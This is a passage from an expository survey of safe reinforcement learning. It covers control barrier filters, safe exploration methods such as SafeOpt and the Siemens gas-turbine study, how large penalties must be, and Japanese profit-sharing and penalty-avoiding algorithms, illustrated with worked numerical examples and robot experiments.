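A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α = 1, the car could still coast at 60 metres. If the learner controls several motors, the permitted actions usually lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the filter moves a forbidden request to the nearest point on that boundary. Yakubovich's algorithm uses the same kind of projection, but to correct the controller's settings instead of the action.

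The filter works regardless of how the learner chose its request. Rauscher, Kimmel and Hirche, in Munich, used this property in *Constrained Robot Control Using Control Barrier Functions* to combine any desired robot behaviour with limits on joints, speed, force and workspace. The limits can also apply to battery charge. Ames and colleagues had six small robots monitor an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last. Each robot had to keep enough energy to reach a charging station, so it turned back before its charge fell too low to get there.

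They also tested a filter on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, with a tilt limit of 15 degrees either way. Using the tilt itself as h would have ignored other physical limits, much as the gap alone ignores the car's speed. They therefore computed the recoverable states on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points and fitted a polynomial to the result. The controller took an average of 0.4 milliseconds per decision on a small on-board computer. With the filter on, the Segway stayed within the limit when they commanded larger tilts and stayed upright when they kicked it. It did neither with the filter off. The tests show that the method can run on real hardware, but a few demonstrations can't rule out that the fitted polynomial puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place.

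A filter also changes what the learner experiences. If it prevents every crash, the learner may never find out that its requests were dangerous. It could go on requesting acceleration at 40 metres, and would be safe only as long as the filter kept working.

### Exploring a gas turbine

All of this assumes that somebody knows how the system responds. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens in Munich asked how a learner could learn this from an industrial plant without damaging it. Their definitions match the distinction between allowed and recoverable states. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is *critical* if the learner can still escape but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical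 state.

The method uses a *backup policy*, which leads the system from a critical state back to familiar, safe ones. It also uses a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner tried an action once and then switched to the backup policy. The learner tries the action only if this estimate is above the threshold. It explores in levels, trying everything that seems safe near its starting point before it moves further out.

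Many plants already have a cautious controller that can serve as the backup policy. Where there is none, Hans and colleagues learn one with a changed Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = min over s′ of min[ r, maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

A learner can value an action by the worst single reward that can follow it, instead of by the sum of all rewards. A large gain then can't make up for a later fatal transition.

They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it can also cause a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine. At each step the learner raises the fuel level f by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The new humming m is then the larger of 2f times the old humming and f/5, and the reward is

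r = 4f² − ((m − f/5)/5)²

A reward below −1 is fatal. Above a fuel level of 0.5, the humming amplifies itself, so a state can have a high reward even when a fatal one can no longer be avoided. For example, at a fuel level of f = 0.95 and humming of m = 4, the reward is about 3.0, well above the best policy's long-run average of 1.166. Even if the learner cuts the fuel at once, the humming rises to 7.2 and then to 12.2, and the second reward is −2.9. The other actions lead to a fatal reward just as soon.

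In the first of two experiments, the backup policy was a rule that raised the fuel if it was at or below 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. In the second, the learner derived its backup policy from 324 transitions that a teacher had recorded. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition. The second explored a smaller area because its backup policy was worse and made more actions look dangerous. One learning method still reached the best possible average of 1.166 when trained on the data from either experiment. Another averaged 1.164 with the first set of data and 1.132 with the second.

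Safe exploration therefore had almost no downside here, but the task was easy, with two state variables, no randomness and a safe starting state. The safety function was an estimate with no limit on its error, so the absence of failures in two runs does not guarantee safety. Hans and colleagues named high-dimensional systems and the size of this error as open problems, and planned to apply the method to a real plant. Siemens obtained an American patent in 2013 for Hans, Schafer and colleagues' *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*.

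### SafeOpt and its successors

In 2015, Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause, from the California Institute of Technology and ETH Zurich, introduced SafeOpt, a method that dealt with the missing error estimate. It looks for the best setting of a system without ever trying one whose performance is below a safe minimum. It needs one setting known to be safe and a limit on how quickly performance can change from one setting to the next.

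Suppose the minimum safe performance is 0, performance changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, and a setting of 1 has a performance of 3. Every setting from 1 to 2.5 must be safe, because performance can't fall below 0 within 1.5 units. If a trial at 2.5 gives a performance of 1, the safe range extends to 3. If a trial at 3 gives 0.4, it extends to 3.2. Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to estimate an interval for each setting's performance, and judges safety by the lower end of that interval. It then tries the most uncertain of the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe range.

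Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the method never tries an unsafe setting and comes close to the best one it can reach safely. So if the safe settings form two groups separated by dangerous ones, the method never crosses to the second group, even if the best setting is there. The proof also depends on the assumed limit on how fast performance can change. If performance can actually change by 4 per unit, a setting of 2 could already be unsafe.

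Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Krause used the method in 2016 to tune the controller of a real quadrotor drone. Each trial flight could start afresh, but a learner that moves from state to state can get stuck. Matteo Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the method to this harder case the same year. Their simulated rover explored unknown terrain and could enter a new spot only if it was confident that the spot was safe and that it could return from there. In 2017 the Zurich group combined this kind of exploration with a Lyapunov function. Their learner collected data only in the region where the function would decrease under every plausible model, and the region grew as the model improved. It trained a neural-network controller for a simulated pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

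Other European groups relaxed different assumptions. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, from Delft, replaces the safety function for the whole state space with ranges for how the system might respond. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, by Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues in Prague (2016), allows some trials to go badly but limits their probability. The group tested this on a real search-and-rescue rover with movable flippers that help it over obstacles.

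### How large must a penalty be?

An engineer who can't build a filter might give the learner a large penalty for failure instead. In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues, based mainly in Aachen and Stuttgart, used Aubin's viability kernel to work out when this is enough. They proved that if every state outside the kernel leads to failure within some fixed time, any penalty above some finite threshold keeps every optimal policy inside the kernel. These policies are also the best of all the safe ones, and raising the penalty further doesn't change them.

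One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point a second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where it loses nothing more. A mistake in the reward gives it 1 point a second while it falls off the near edge. The robot starts at the near edge and needs five seconds to reach the far end. A reward's weight shrinks by a factor of 2.72 with each second of delay, so crossing to the far end is worth −0.99. If the fall takes one second, falling is worth 0.63 − 0.37p, where p is the penalty for hitting the ground. The robot stays on the shelf if p is more than about 4.4.

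If the fall takes five seconds, the same calculation gives a required penalty of 295. The penalty comes so late that it keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight, while the robot keeps collecting points during the fall. The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with the time between the fatal mistake and the failure. Penalising the earliest sign that failure is certain, such as leaving the shelf, rather than the impact helps.

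The smallest sufficient penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for three rewards in a simulation of a satellite that had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When the satellite earned a single point only for being at rest in the right orbit, any penalty was enough. When it also earned the point for passing near the orbit at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. A third reward, which only discouraged high speed and fuel use, needed 136. A penalty of 100 would therefore have been too small for two of the three rewards, and nothing in the rewards themselves would have shown this.

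The result applies only if the aim is never to fail. If the designer accepts a small risk, a penalty can't reliably produce that level of risk, as we saw with the cart in the first section. The result also describes only the final policy, so the learner may fail many times during learning. Massiani and colleagues say that the proof breaks down for neural networks, because changing the value of one state also changes the values of others. It was still an open question whether a finite penalty is enough for these networks. Japanese researchers instead kept penalties separate from rewards, in the form of penalty rules.

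### Where the safe set comes from

The most common objection to safety filters is that they move the difficulty to finding h. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the systematic design of these functions as an open problem. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as variables are added. The Segway's grid had about 422,000 points for three variables, and an equally fine grid for six would have 178 billion. Blanchini and Miani describe the choice as "conservative or intractable", since a method that is easy to compute will usually rule out some safe states. They still find exact solutions useful in small cases, because these show how much of the safe region a simpler method excludes.

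Backup policies are one way to avoid the grid. The function h(x) can be the smallest margin the system would ever have if it switched to its backup policy now. For the car, with full braking as the backup policy, this is the gap left when it stops, d − v²/10, which is the h used above. A computer can find this margin by simulating a single path, however many variables there are. But the result depends on how good the backup policy is. If the car's backup policy brakes at 3 m/s², the filter requires 67 metres at 20 m/s instead of 40. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an additional backup policy that enlarges the safe set, and reports no safety violations during training. The Michigan drone planner described in an earlier section relies on a similar idea.

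Other researchers start with a small set of states already known to be safe. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in Stockholm, extend such a set in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*. For the car, the known set could be the states in which it stands still. A four-second prediction is then enough to show that a car at 20 m/s can stop in time, so there is no need to predict its path indefinitely. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) instead starts with the allowed set and shrinks it in stages until the actuators are strong enough to hold the system inside what remains.

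A second objection is that h depends on a model, which may be wrong. On a wet road the car might brake at only 2.5 m/s² and need 80 metres to stop, but a filter designed for a dry road would still treat 60 metres as safe. Even on a dry road, a delay of a tenth of a second adds two metres. Ames and colleagues reply that their condition also pulls a system back if a small error pushes it out of the safe set. That works for a robot with power to spare, but not for a car that is already braking as hard as it can. The better reply is to allow for the worst case in advance, as Krasovskii and Subbotin did with the wind. The Delft and Zurich methods estimate how large that allowance needs to be. A larger allowance shrinks the safe set, and if the possible disturbances are large enough there may be no safe states left. Massiani and colleagues suggest that a limit on risk is then a more suitable aim.

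Engineers have accepted these drawbacks for some systems they can model well. *Flight Control with Operational Constraints* (2026) uses Nagumo's theorem to keep an aircraft's controls and responses within prescribed limits. Commercial software also includes filters of this kind, as MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* describes.

The hardest objection is that nobody can express some harms as a function of measured quantities. Sensors can measure a gap, a tilt or a battery level, but it is much less clear what h should be for a robot that must not frighten a patient. Hans and colleagues define a fatal transition by its reward, which helps only if the reward reflects the harm. One reply is to learn h from examples, and *Designing Control Barrier Functions* lists recent work that does this with expert demonstrations. The guarantee then applies to the learned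 boundary, which may not be the one the experts had in mind. If they demonstrated driving only on dry roads, the learned boundary could still be a gap of 40 metres in the rain.

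## What does Japanese exploitation-oriented learning aim for instead of the best policy?

A safety filter works only if somebody can state where the danger begins. The Japanese engineers who developed exploitation-oriented learning (XoL) doubted that a designer could even choose the right reward. Miyazaki, Kimura and Kobayashi explained in *Theory and Applications of Reinforcement Learning Based on Profit Sharing* (1999) that reinforcement learning attracted them because the designer only has to express what is wanted, and the learner works out how to do it. But the designer has to express it as a number, and in the first section the cart's choice between the ledge and the corridor depended on whether the penalty for a fall was above or below 10. An engineer may be sure that a fall is worse than a late delivery without knowing how many times worse. Miyazaki, Namatame and Kobayashi warn in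 *Proposal and Evaluation of the Improved Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm* (2009) that badly chosen values can produce unexpected behaviour. XoL only requires the designer to rank rewards and penalties by importance.

They also wanted learning to take few trials, because the endless experimenting that Q-learning's guarantee requires is rarely practical on a real machine.

A 1994 grant summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, describes two opposite approaches by the same group. In *k-certainty exploration*, the learner collected statistics on its actions, concentrated on those it knew least about, and computed the optimal policy once it had enough data. In the other approach, which became XoL, the learner built on whatever had already worked. The group wanted this learner to avoid reinforcing rules that are useless for getting a reward (local rationality)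 and to keep getting some reward (global rationality).

A policy with the second property is rational, since its average reward is above zero. This is a much lower standard than Yakubovich's, because his designer could choose how small the error had to be. If the cart falls from the ledge on nine trips out of ten, its policy is still rational, because the tenth trip earns a reward. The standard excludes only policies that earn nothing, such as driving in circles forever. XoL's protection against harm comes from separate rules about penalties, which the next section covers.

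### Episodes and detours

Suppose a cart can recognise three places, x, y and z, and has two actions, a and b. The rule xa means "in x, do a". An *episode* is the sequence of rules between one reward and the next. In an example from Miyazaki and colleagues, the first episode is

xb, xa, ya, za, yb

A *detour* is a part of an episode that brings the learner back to a place it has already been, where it then does something different. The two detours in this episode are xb, which leaves the cart in x, and ya followed by za, which takes it from y back to y.

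A rule is *irrational* if it has been on a detour in every episode so far, and *rational* otherwise. After the first episode, xa and yb are rational, while xb, ya and za are irrational. Suppose the second episode is xa, za, yb, because action a happens to take the cart from x to z this time. This episode has no detour, so za becomes rational. An irrational rule may therefore just be one that hasn't been useful yet.

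### How profit sharing works

The main XoL method is *profit sharing*. John Holland proposed it in the 1980s as part of a larger learning system, and John Grefenstette combined it with a genetic algorithm. Miyazaki, Yamamura and Kobayashi showed in 1994 that it could work as a reinforcement-learning method in its own right. Matsui and Ohwada (2008), in *Rationality of Profit Sharing Based on Expected Value*, describe the procedure:

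1. The learner gives every rule the same small positive weight.
2. In each state it chooses an action at random, favouring rules with larger weights, and stores the rule it used.
3. When a reward arrives, it adds a payment to the weight of every stored rule. The last rule receives the full reward and earlier rules receive less.
4. It clears the stored episode and starts again.

A rule that is used several times in an episode receives credit several times, which can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a state has four actions. Three exit straight to a reward of 100, and the fourth loops back to the same state. If a rule receives the full reward each time it is used, a learner that takes the loop five times and then exits adds 500 to the loop's weight and only 100 to the exit's. It is then more likely to take the loop in the next episode, and the difference in weight can keep growing.

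### The rationality theorem

The 1994 theorem gives the condition that prevents this. Let f₀ be the payment to the last rule of an episode and fᵢ the payment to the rule i steps earlier. In *The consideration of the reinforcement function for Profit Sharing*, Uemura, Tatsumi and Kitamura (2003) write the condition as

L (fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁ + … + f_W) < fᵢ₋₁ for i = 1, 2, …, W

where W is the length of the episode and L is the largest number of rational rules that can compete in one state. Each payment must be more than L times the sum of all the payments to the rules before it.

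The factor L is there because the exits share the credit and the loop doesn't. The hardest case is a state with one loop and several exits, since the learner may use a different exit each time but always the same loop. Suppose credit shrinks to a quarter at each step back. If the learner goes around the loop five times and then exits, the loop's weight grows by 25 + 6.25 + 1.56 + 0.39 + 0.10, or about 33.3, and the exit's weight grows by 100. If this happens three times with three different exits, the loop has gained 99.9 and each exit 100.

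The same calculation works for any number of actions M. At most M − 1 rational rules can compete with an irrational one. If payments shrink by a factor of M at each step, the earlier payments add up to less than

1/M + 1/M² + 1/M³ + … = 1/(M − 1)

of the current one. Multiplying by M − 1 gives less than 1, so the condition holds however long the episode is.

The condition also guarantees global rationality. A longer loop can consist entirely of rational rules, so suppressing irrational ones isn't enough to prevent it. Uemura and colleagues give the argument for a loop through two states, x and y. Each state has one rule that continues round the loop and one that leaves it for the reward. A learner that always follows the largest weight gets stuck only if the loop rule has gained more than the exit in both states. But if an episode leaves from x, the exit at x gains more than the loop rule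 there. The loop rule at x can therefore have got ahead only through episodes that left from y, and in those the exit at y gained more than the loop rule at x. The same is true with x and y exchanged. Together these give

exit at x < loop at x < exit at y < loop at y < exit at x

which is impossible.

This guarantee holds even in the worst case, so no run of bad luck can break it. But within a single state, it only ensures that an irrational rule never becomes the most strongly reinforced one, and such a rule can come very close. With weights of about 99.9 for the loop and 100 for each exit, a learner that chooses in proportion to the weights would take the loop a quarter of the time.

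### Why long tasks are slow

With four actions, a rule ten steps before the last one receives about a millionth of the reward (1/4¹⁰). If the reward is 10 and every weight starts at 0.01, doubling that rule's weight takes more than a thousand successes. In Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, the same action would eventually be worth about 35 per cent of the reward. More actions make the rule's share even smaller, and Matsui and Ohwada call the 1994 condition impractical for this reason.

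Uemura and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze with four actions and a shortest path of 14 steps. When they made the maze three times as long and three times as wide, ordinary profit sharing showed no sign of learning. They solved this by suppressing only the rule that enters a loop, since the agent may need the rules inside it to get out again. Credit stays constant along the episode and shrinks only where there was a loop, so in an episode without loops the first rule gets as much credit as the last. The method still satisfies global rationality. In the larger maze, it reached 90 per cent of its final performance after about 45,600 actions, compared with 22,000 in a maze of twice the original length and width. In the journal version, *About the Reinforcement Function for Profit Sharing*, Uemura and Tatsumi (2004) conclude that performance doesn't depend on the size of the environment,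 which can't mean learning time, because that grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

An even simpler remedy is to delete loops from memory before assigning any credit. Arai, Sycara and Payne tested this in *Experience-based Reinforcement Learning to Acquire Effective Behavior in a Multi-agent Domain*, using a simulated evacuation in which two vehicles had to find shelters that moved between episodes. On a grid of 15 by 15 squares, Q-learning still needed an average of 1,260 steps after 100,000 episodes. Profit sharing needed fewer than 200, either with loops deleted or with credit assigned according to the theorem. The vehicles could see only two squares in each direction, which put Q-learning at a particular disadvantage.

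Other researchers kept the shrinking credit but gave up the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a learner takes the loop with probability p each time it is in the state, and credit shrinks by a factor γ per step. Matsui and Ohwada's formulas imply that the loop's expected credit is γp/(1 − γp) times the reward, while the exits together receive credit equal to the reward. The loop's share of the total is therefore γp. This is less than p whenever γ is below 1, so the loop's probability tends to fall, however many actions there are. With p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, for example, the loop receives 63 per cent of the credit, although the learner takes it 70 per cent of the time.

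Kawai, Ueno and Tatsumi (2005), in *The consideration of rationality of Profit Sharing with roulette action selection*, had already used this kind of argument and tested it on a line of 251 positions with 40 possible moves in each, where the shortest route took 13 steps. The 1994 theorem requires γ to be at most 1/40, or 0.025. A learner with γ = 0.7 violated this condition but earned more reward. With γ = 0.7, the first rule of a 13-step episode receives 1.4 per cent of the reward, compared with less than a billionth of a billionth with γ = 0.025.

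These results are weaker than the original theorem. With γ = 0.9, a learner that loops five times before leaving still gives the loop 3.7 times as much credit as the exit. Kawai and colleagues found that loops disappear more slowly as γ approaches 1, and they had no proof for loops through several states when actions have random results. Matsui and Ohwada left out their proofs for lack of space. Koujaku, Watanabe and Igarashi (2012), in *A Rationally Oriented Forgettable Profit Sharing*, warn that relaxed methods can produce many irrational loops. Their learner uses a relaxed method but forgets the loops it has reinforced, and in simulations it learned more efficiently than conventional profit sharing.

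### When two places look the same

Profit sharing credits each rule according to what followed in that episode. It doesn't use the Bellman equation or any other estimate, so an error in one estimate doesn't spread to others as it can in Q-learning.

This matters when the learner's sensors can't tell two states apart, a problem known as *perceptual aliasing*. In an example from Arai and colleagues, one state is two steps from the goal and another is eight steps away, but they look identical. A learner that visits both equally often estimates the distance as five steps. Suppose it is now next to the distant state, and its other neighbour really is six steps from the goal. It moves to the distant state because five is less than six. There it takes the action that works in the nearer state, which brings it straight back. It can repeat this loop forever, and its policy is then irrational even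 though every update followed the formula. Profit sharing that assigns credit suitably favours the action that leads out of the loop, because every successful episode had to include it.

In *Applying Action-Preference Learning Algorithms to POMDPs*, Matsui, Inuzuka and Seki (2003) compared three versions of profit sharing with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, on three problems of this kind. In the first problem, two actions were each worth 1 on average, because each earned 2 in one of two identical-looking states and nothing in the other. A third action led to a detour worth about 0.9. Because these values are so close, the random selection used for Sarsa(λ) would take the detour about 23 per cent of the time. Sarsa(λ) earned much less than profit sharing during learning, but did not have this problem when it always took its highest-valued action.

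The hardest of the three was a simulated office with 89 states and only 16 possible sensor readings. The sensors missed a wall 10 per cent of the time and reported one that wasn't there 5 per cent of the time. The best version of profit sharing reached the goal more often and in fewer steps than the other methods. But another version, which stored only the first use of each rule, did worse than random movement when it always chose the rule with the largest weight. So avoiding the Bellman equation isn't enough to cope with unreliable sensors.

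Miyazaki and Kobayashi (2003), in *An Extention of Profit Sharing to Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore looked for a guarantee that holds however many states look alike. Their method PS-r combines profit sharing with random selection. At worst, the number of steps it needs to reach a reward, divided by the number for purely random selection, is

r (1 + (M − 1)/r)ⁿ / Mⁿ

Here M is the number of actions and n is the largest number of states that look the same. The formula applies to a learner that chooses a previously successful rule r times as often as each alternative. With four actions and two identical-looking states, r = 3 gives a ratio of 0.75, r = 9 gives 1, and r = 20 gives about 1.65. Relying too heavily on past success can therefore be worse than acting at random.

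An improved version, PS-r*, finds a policy that is no worse than a random walk, provided there is only one type of reward. This is a very low standard, but Q-learning can't guarantee even that here, as the learner stuck between two states shows. PS-r* needs memory proportional to MN², where M is the number of actions and N is the number of different sensor readings. Miyazaki and Kobayashi (2009) reduced this to MN in *Exploitation-Oriented Learning PS-r#*. With four actions and 1,000 readings, this reduces the memory from millions of entries to thousands.

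Because XoL strongly reinforces its early successes, it can settle on the first route that works and miss the best policy. Miyazaki and colleagues write that it can still find the optimum by starting several times, but it has to erase everything it has learned before each new attempt. A cart that has settled on the corridor would have to forget it to discover the ledge, and only luck kept it from settling on the ledge first. Matsui and colleagues add that profit sharing in this form can't handle negative rewards, because the weights determine probabilities and so can't go below zero.

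### Atari, air conditioning and Angry Birds

Recent work combines profit sharing with neural networks. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces Q-learning's table of values with a network, and became known for learning Atari games from the screen. In *Exploitation-Oriented Learning with Deep Learning*, Miyazaki (2017) added profit sharing to a DQN and tested the combination on Atari 2600 games, where it learned stably and with less trial and error than the DQN alone. In a grant report, *Research on the innovative evolution of deep reinforcement learning*, Miyazaki (2024) writes that methods of this kind needed a tenth as many trials as a DQN on some problems, but acknowledges that their results often varied from run to run. That is a serious weakness for a method meant to need few trials, because an engineer may not be able to do a second run. Kodama, Harada and Miyazaki (2020) combined profit sharing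 with a faster, distributed DQN in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Using Profit Sharing for Learning Acceleration*.

Miyazaki's group designed its next method, Deep Profit Sharing, to reduce this variation. In a simulated road network with nine sets of traffic lights, the method cut waiting times by about 30 per cent compared with an existing deep-learning method, and its results varied less over ten runs. Another simulation tested control of a home battery and air conditioning in Tokyo during July and August. The table shows how many hours the room was outside its comfortable temperature range.

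| Degrees outside the range | Existing method | Deep Profit Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 222 | 217 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 84 | 59 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 26 | 7 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 8 | 0 |

The total time outside the range fell by 17 per cent, from 340 hours to 283, but the time spent more than one degree outside it fell by 79 per cent, with no increase in the electricity bill. This result is the most relevant to safety because the large errors shrank most. However, the rationality theorem does not predict it, and the comparison covers only one simulated summer.

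In *Enhanced Naive Agent in Angry Birds AI Competition via Exploitation-Oriented Learning*, Miyazaki (2024) added profit sharing to the organisers' baseline agent for an annual Angry Birds contest, which improved the agent in numerical experiments. He also let several agents learn which level to play, and used the work to test an earlier theorem about sharing rewards.

That theorem comes from Miyazaki and Kobayashi's *Rationality of Reward Sharing in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (1999). When one agent earns a reward R, the others may receive an indirect reward μR to encourage cooperation. But this also pays them for whatever they happened to be doing, including going round in circles. The agents are certain to stay rational only if

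μ < (M − 1) / [M^W (1 − (1/M)^W₀)(n − 1)L]

where n is now the number of agents, and W and W₀ are the longest episodes of the agents that earn the reward directly and indirectly. With two agents, four actions, three competing rational rules and episodes of at most three steps, the indirect reward must be less than 1/63 of the direct one. With episodes of ten steps, it must be less than about a millionth.

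## Why treat a penalty as something other than a negative reward?

Suppose a cart can choose between two routes. The safe route earns a reward of 1 per trip. The risky route earns 2, but 5 per cent of trips end in a crash. A learner that adds rewards and penalties into one total needs a penalty for the crash. If the penalty is 10, the risky route is worth 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 per trip, so the learner takes it. At 20 the two routes are equal, and only a larger penalty keeps the cart on the safe one.

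The designer has to guess that penalty, and the guess can go out of date. If customers start to pay 3 for the faster delivery, the penalty for a crash has to be more than 40 to keep the cart on the safe route. The designer also can't work out this threshold without knowing how often the cart crashes.

An enormous penalty avoids the guessing if some useful option is completely safe, and Massiani and colleagues proved a version of this. But if even the safe route ends in a crash once in a thousand trips, a penalty of a million makes a trip on it worth 1 − 1,000 = −999, and the cart does best to stay in the garage. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, add that with a large negative reward, the designer does not know how probable a failure is. They also think that when a chemical plant's return measures its yield, it is inappropriate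 to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people.

### Marking what leads to a penalty

Miyazaki, Tsuboi and Kobayashi (2001) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making* that engineers expect a machine to avoid all penalties, which is a different aim from maximizing expected reward. The paper, published in Japanese, describes the Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making algorithm (PARP), which Miyazaki and Kobayashi had presented in English in 2000. PARP treats a penalty as something that either happens or doesn't, with no size.

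A rule is a *penalty rule* if it has received a penalty or can lead to a penalty state. A state is a *penalty state* if every rule available in it is either a penalty rule or an irrational rule, meaning one that has so far appeared only on detours. Each definition refers to the other, so the algorithm starts from the penalties and works backwards.

Take two states, x and y, each with actions a and b. In y, both actions have received a penalty. In x, action a leads to y and action b leads to the goal.

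1. The algorithm marks ya and yb, because they received penalties directly.
2. It marks state y, because no unmarked rule is left there.
3. It marks xa, because xa leads to a marked state.
4. It leaves state x unmarked, because xb is still available. No new state has a mark, so the procedure stops.

The learner then ignores the marked rules and uses profit sharing, or a similar method, to choose among the others. In x it takes action b and avoids xa, even though xa never received a penalty itself.

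If xb just led back to x, it would be irrational, and x would offer only a penalty rule and an irrational one. The algorithm would then also mark x and every rule that leads to it. It therefore treats a state where the learner is safe but can never earn a reward as a trap.

This is nearly the same elimination that finds a viability kernel, but PARP has no model of the system and uses only the penalties and transitions the learner has already experienced. In the route example, the risky route is an ordinary rule until the first crash, which comes on the 20th trip on average. There is a 36 per cent chance of completing the first 20 trips without a crash. After the first crash, the rule is permanently a penalty rule, regardless of the size of the penalty or how rare crashes are.

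Each penalty thus marks a previously unmarked rule. As long as the learner always has an unmarked alternative, the number of penalties can't exceed the number of rules. Like Yakubovich's limit on corrections, this limits how many failures happen, but not when they happen or how bad they are. It is much less useful, because a realistic task can have tens of thousands of rules.

The first test was noughts and crosses. A harder one was Othello, where a loss is the penalty. In *Improvements of the Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm* (Miyazaki, Tsuboi and Kobayashi, 2002), the learner calculated the next positions when it needed them instead of storing them all. It used records of earlier games and a function that scored positions to narrow down which moves to explore. It could always beat KITTY, a well-known Othello program. This was a strong result, but the conditions were favourable.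 The rules of Othello are known exactly, other people's games supplied much of the knowledge, and losing a game does no damage.

### From a ban to a tolerance

PARP needs a lot of memory on tasks where it can't calculate the next state. To trace penalties backwards, it has to store every state that each rule has led to. With N sensory inputs and M actions there are MN rules, and each can lead to as many as N states, so the memory grows with MN². In a robot soccer task that Miyazaki and colleagues studied in 2009, the robots distinguished 9,000 situations and had seven actions. That makes 63,000 rules and 567 million possible transitions, too many for PARP.

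Penalty Avoiding Profit Sharing, a less computationally demanding method from 2002, searches for penalty rules within one episode at a time. It also keeps two sets of profit-sharing weights, one increased by rewards and the other by penalties. In a state with only penalty rules, the learner takes the one with the smallest penalty weight. Miyazaki and colleagues later explained that this doesn't work because profit sharing only reliably identifies the rule with the largest weight. That rule does lead to a penalty, but the order of the others means little, and the one with the smallest weight may be very dangerous.

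Researchers are still studying how to combine a policy that seeks reward with one that avoids punishment. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) propose a framework that coordinates the two policies using a measure of how much they differ.

The second difficulty with PARP is that, on a real robot, almost any action will sooner or later be followed by a penalty by chance. If one bad outcome is enough to ban a rule, the learner may have no permitted rules left. In that case, the original algorithm estimated each rule's probability of leading to a penalty state and chose the rule with the lowest, which again required the large memory.

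Improved PARP, the version in the 2009 soccer study, uses a simpler estimate that needs only two counts per rule:

penalty level = times judged a penalty rule / times used

The designer also sets a *cutting parameter* c between 0 and 1. The learner treats a rule as a penalty rule only if its penalty level is above c. With c = 0, a single penalty is enough, as in the original algorithm. With c = 1, the learner ignores penalties.

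With the cutting parameter, c, somebody again has to guess a number. The penalty level on the risky route settles near 0.05, so the cart avoids that route if c is 0.01 and may take it if c is 0.1. Once a rule's penalty level is below c, its exact value no longer matters. If c is 0.1, a route that crashes on 9 per cent of trips is as acceptable as one that never crashes.

Early bad luck can also make the learner reject a route that should be permitted, as the risky route should be when c = 0.1. If the first crash comes on the third trip, the penalty level jumps to a third and the learner abandons the route for good, like the cart in the first section that fell on its first crossing of the ledge. Any crash within the first nine trips has this effect, and the chance of one is 37 per cent. Here the mistake makes the cart safer, but in a task where every rule carries some risk, it could just as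 easily remove the best rule.

### What the soccer robots learned

In the 2009 study, two simulated robots had to pass a ball to each other while an opponent tried to intercept it. They received a reward if the ball arrived and they were more than 40 centimetres apart. They received a penalty if the opponent got the ball, if the pass was too short, or if 12 seconds went by without a result. Miyazaki and colleagues added small random errors to the movements and ran each experiment 100 times.

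The 2002 method learned nothing. The researchers tested Improved PARP with cutting parameters from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Success rates rose as the parameter increased to 0.8, but were poor at 0.9 and 1.0, where the robots ignored penalties that mattered. At 0.8, the robots avoided a rule only if it was judged dangerous on more than four uses out of five, which is far from avoiding all penalties. One likely reason this high threshold worked best is that attempts failed so often that most useful actions had a high penalty level.

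The robots ran out of time less often as they learned, but they did not get better at keeping the ball from the opponent. Miyazaki and colleagues attributed this to giving all three kinds of failure the same penalty. Timeouts were the most common failure, so the robots mostly learned to avoid them. The researchers concluded that different kinds of failure should not share one penalty. A penalty without a size avoids the problem of deciding how bad each kind of failure is, but it has the weakness of treating the most frequent failure as the most important one.

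They also suggested varying c during a match. A team that is behind could raise it to go for goals, and a team protecting a lead could lower it.

A second experiment used three real robots under an overhead camera, with c fixed at 0.8. In four runs, Improved PARP learned to pass much faster than Q-learning. Four runs of one task are weak evidence, but they show that the method works with real sensors and motors.

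Later studies addressed the practical obstacles one by one. In 2010, Miyazaki and colleagues noted that results depend heavily on the cutting parameter, which designers had been setting through preliminary experiments. They proposed learning it over several restarts instead. Both methods require the learner to try settings that are too permissive, which is acceptable in a soccer task but not in a chemical plant.

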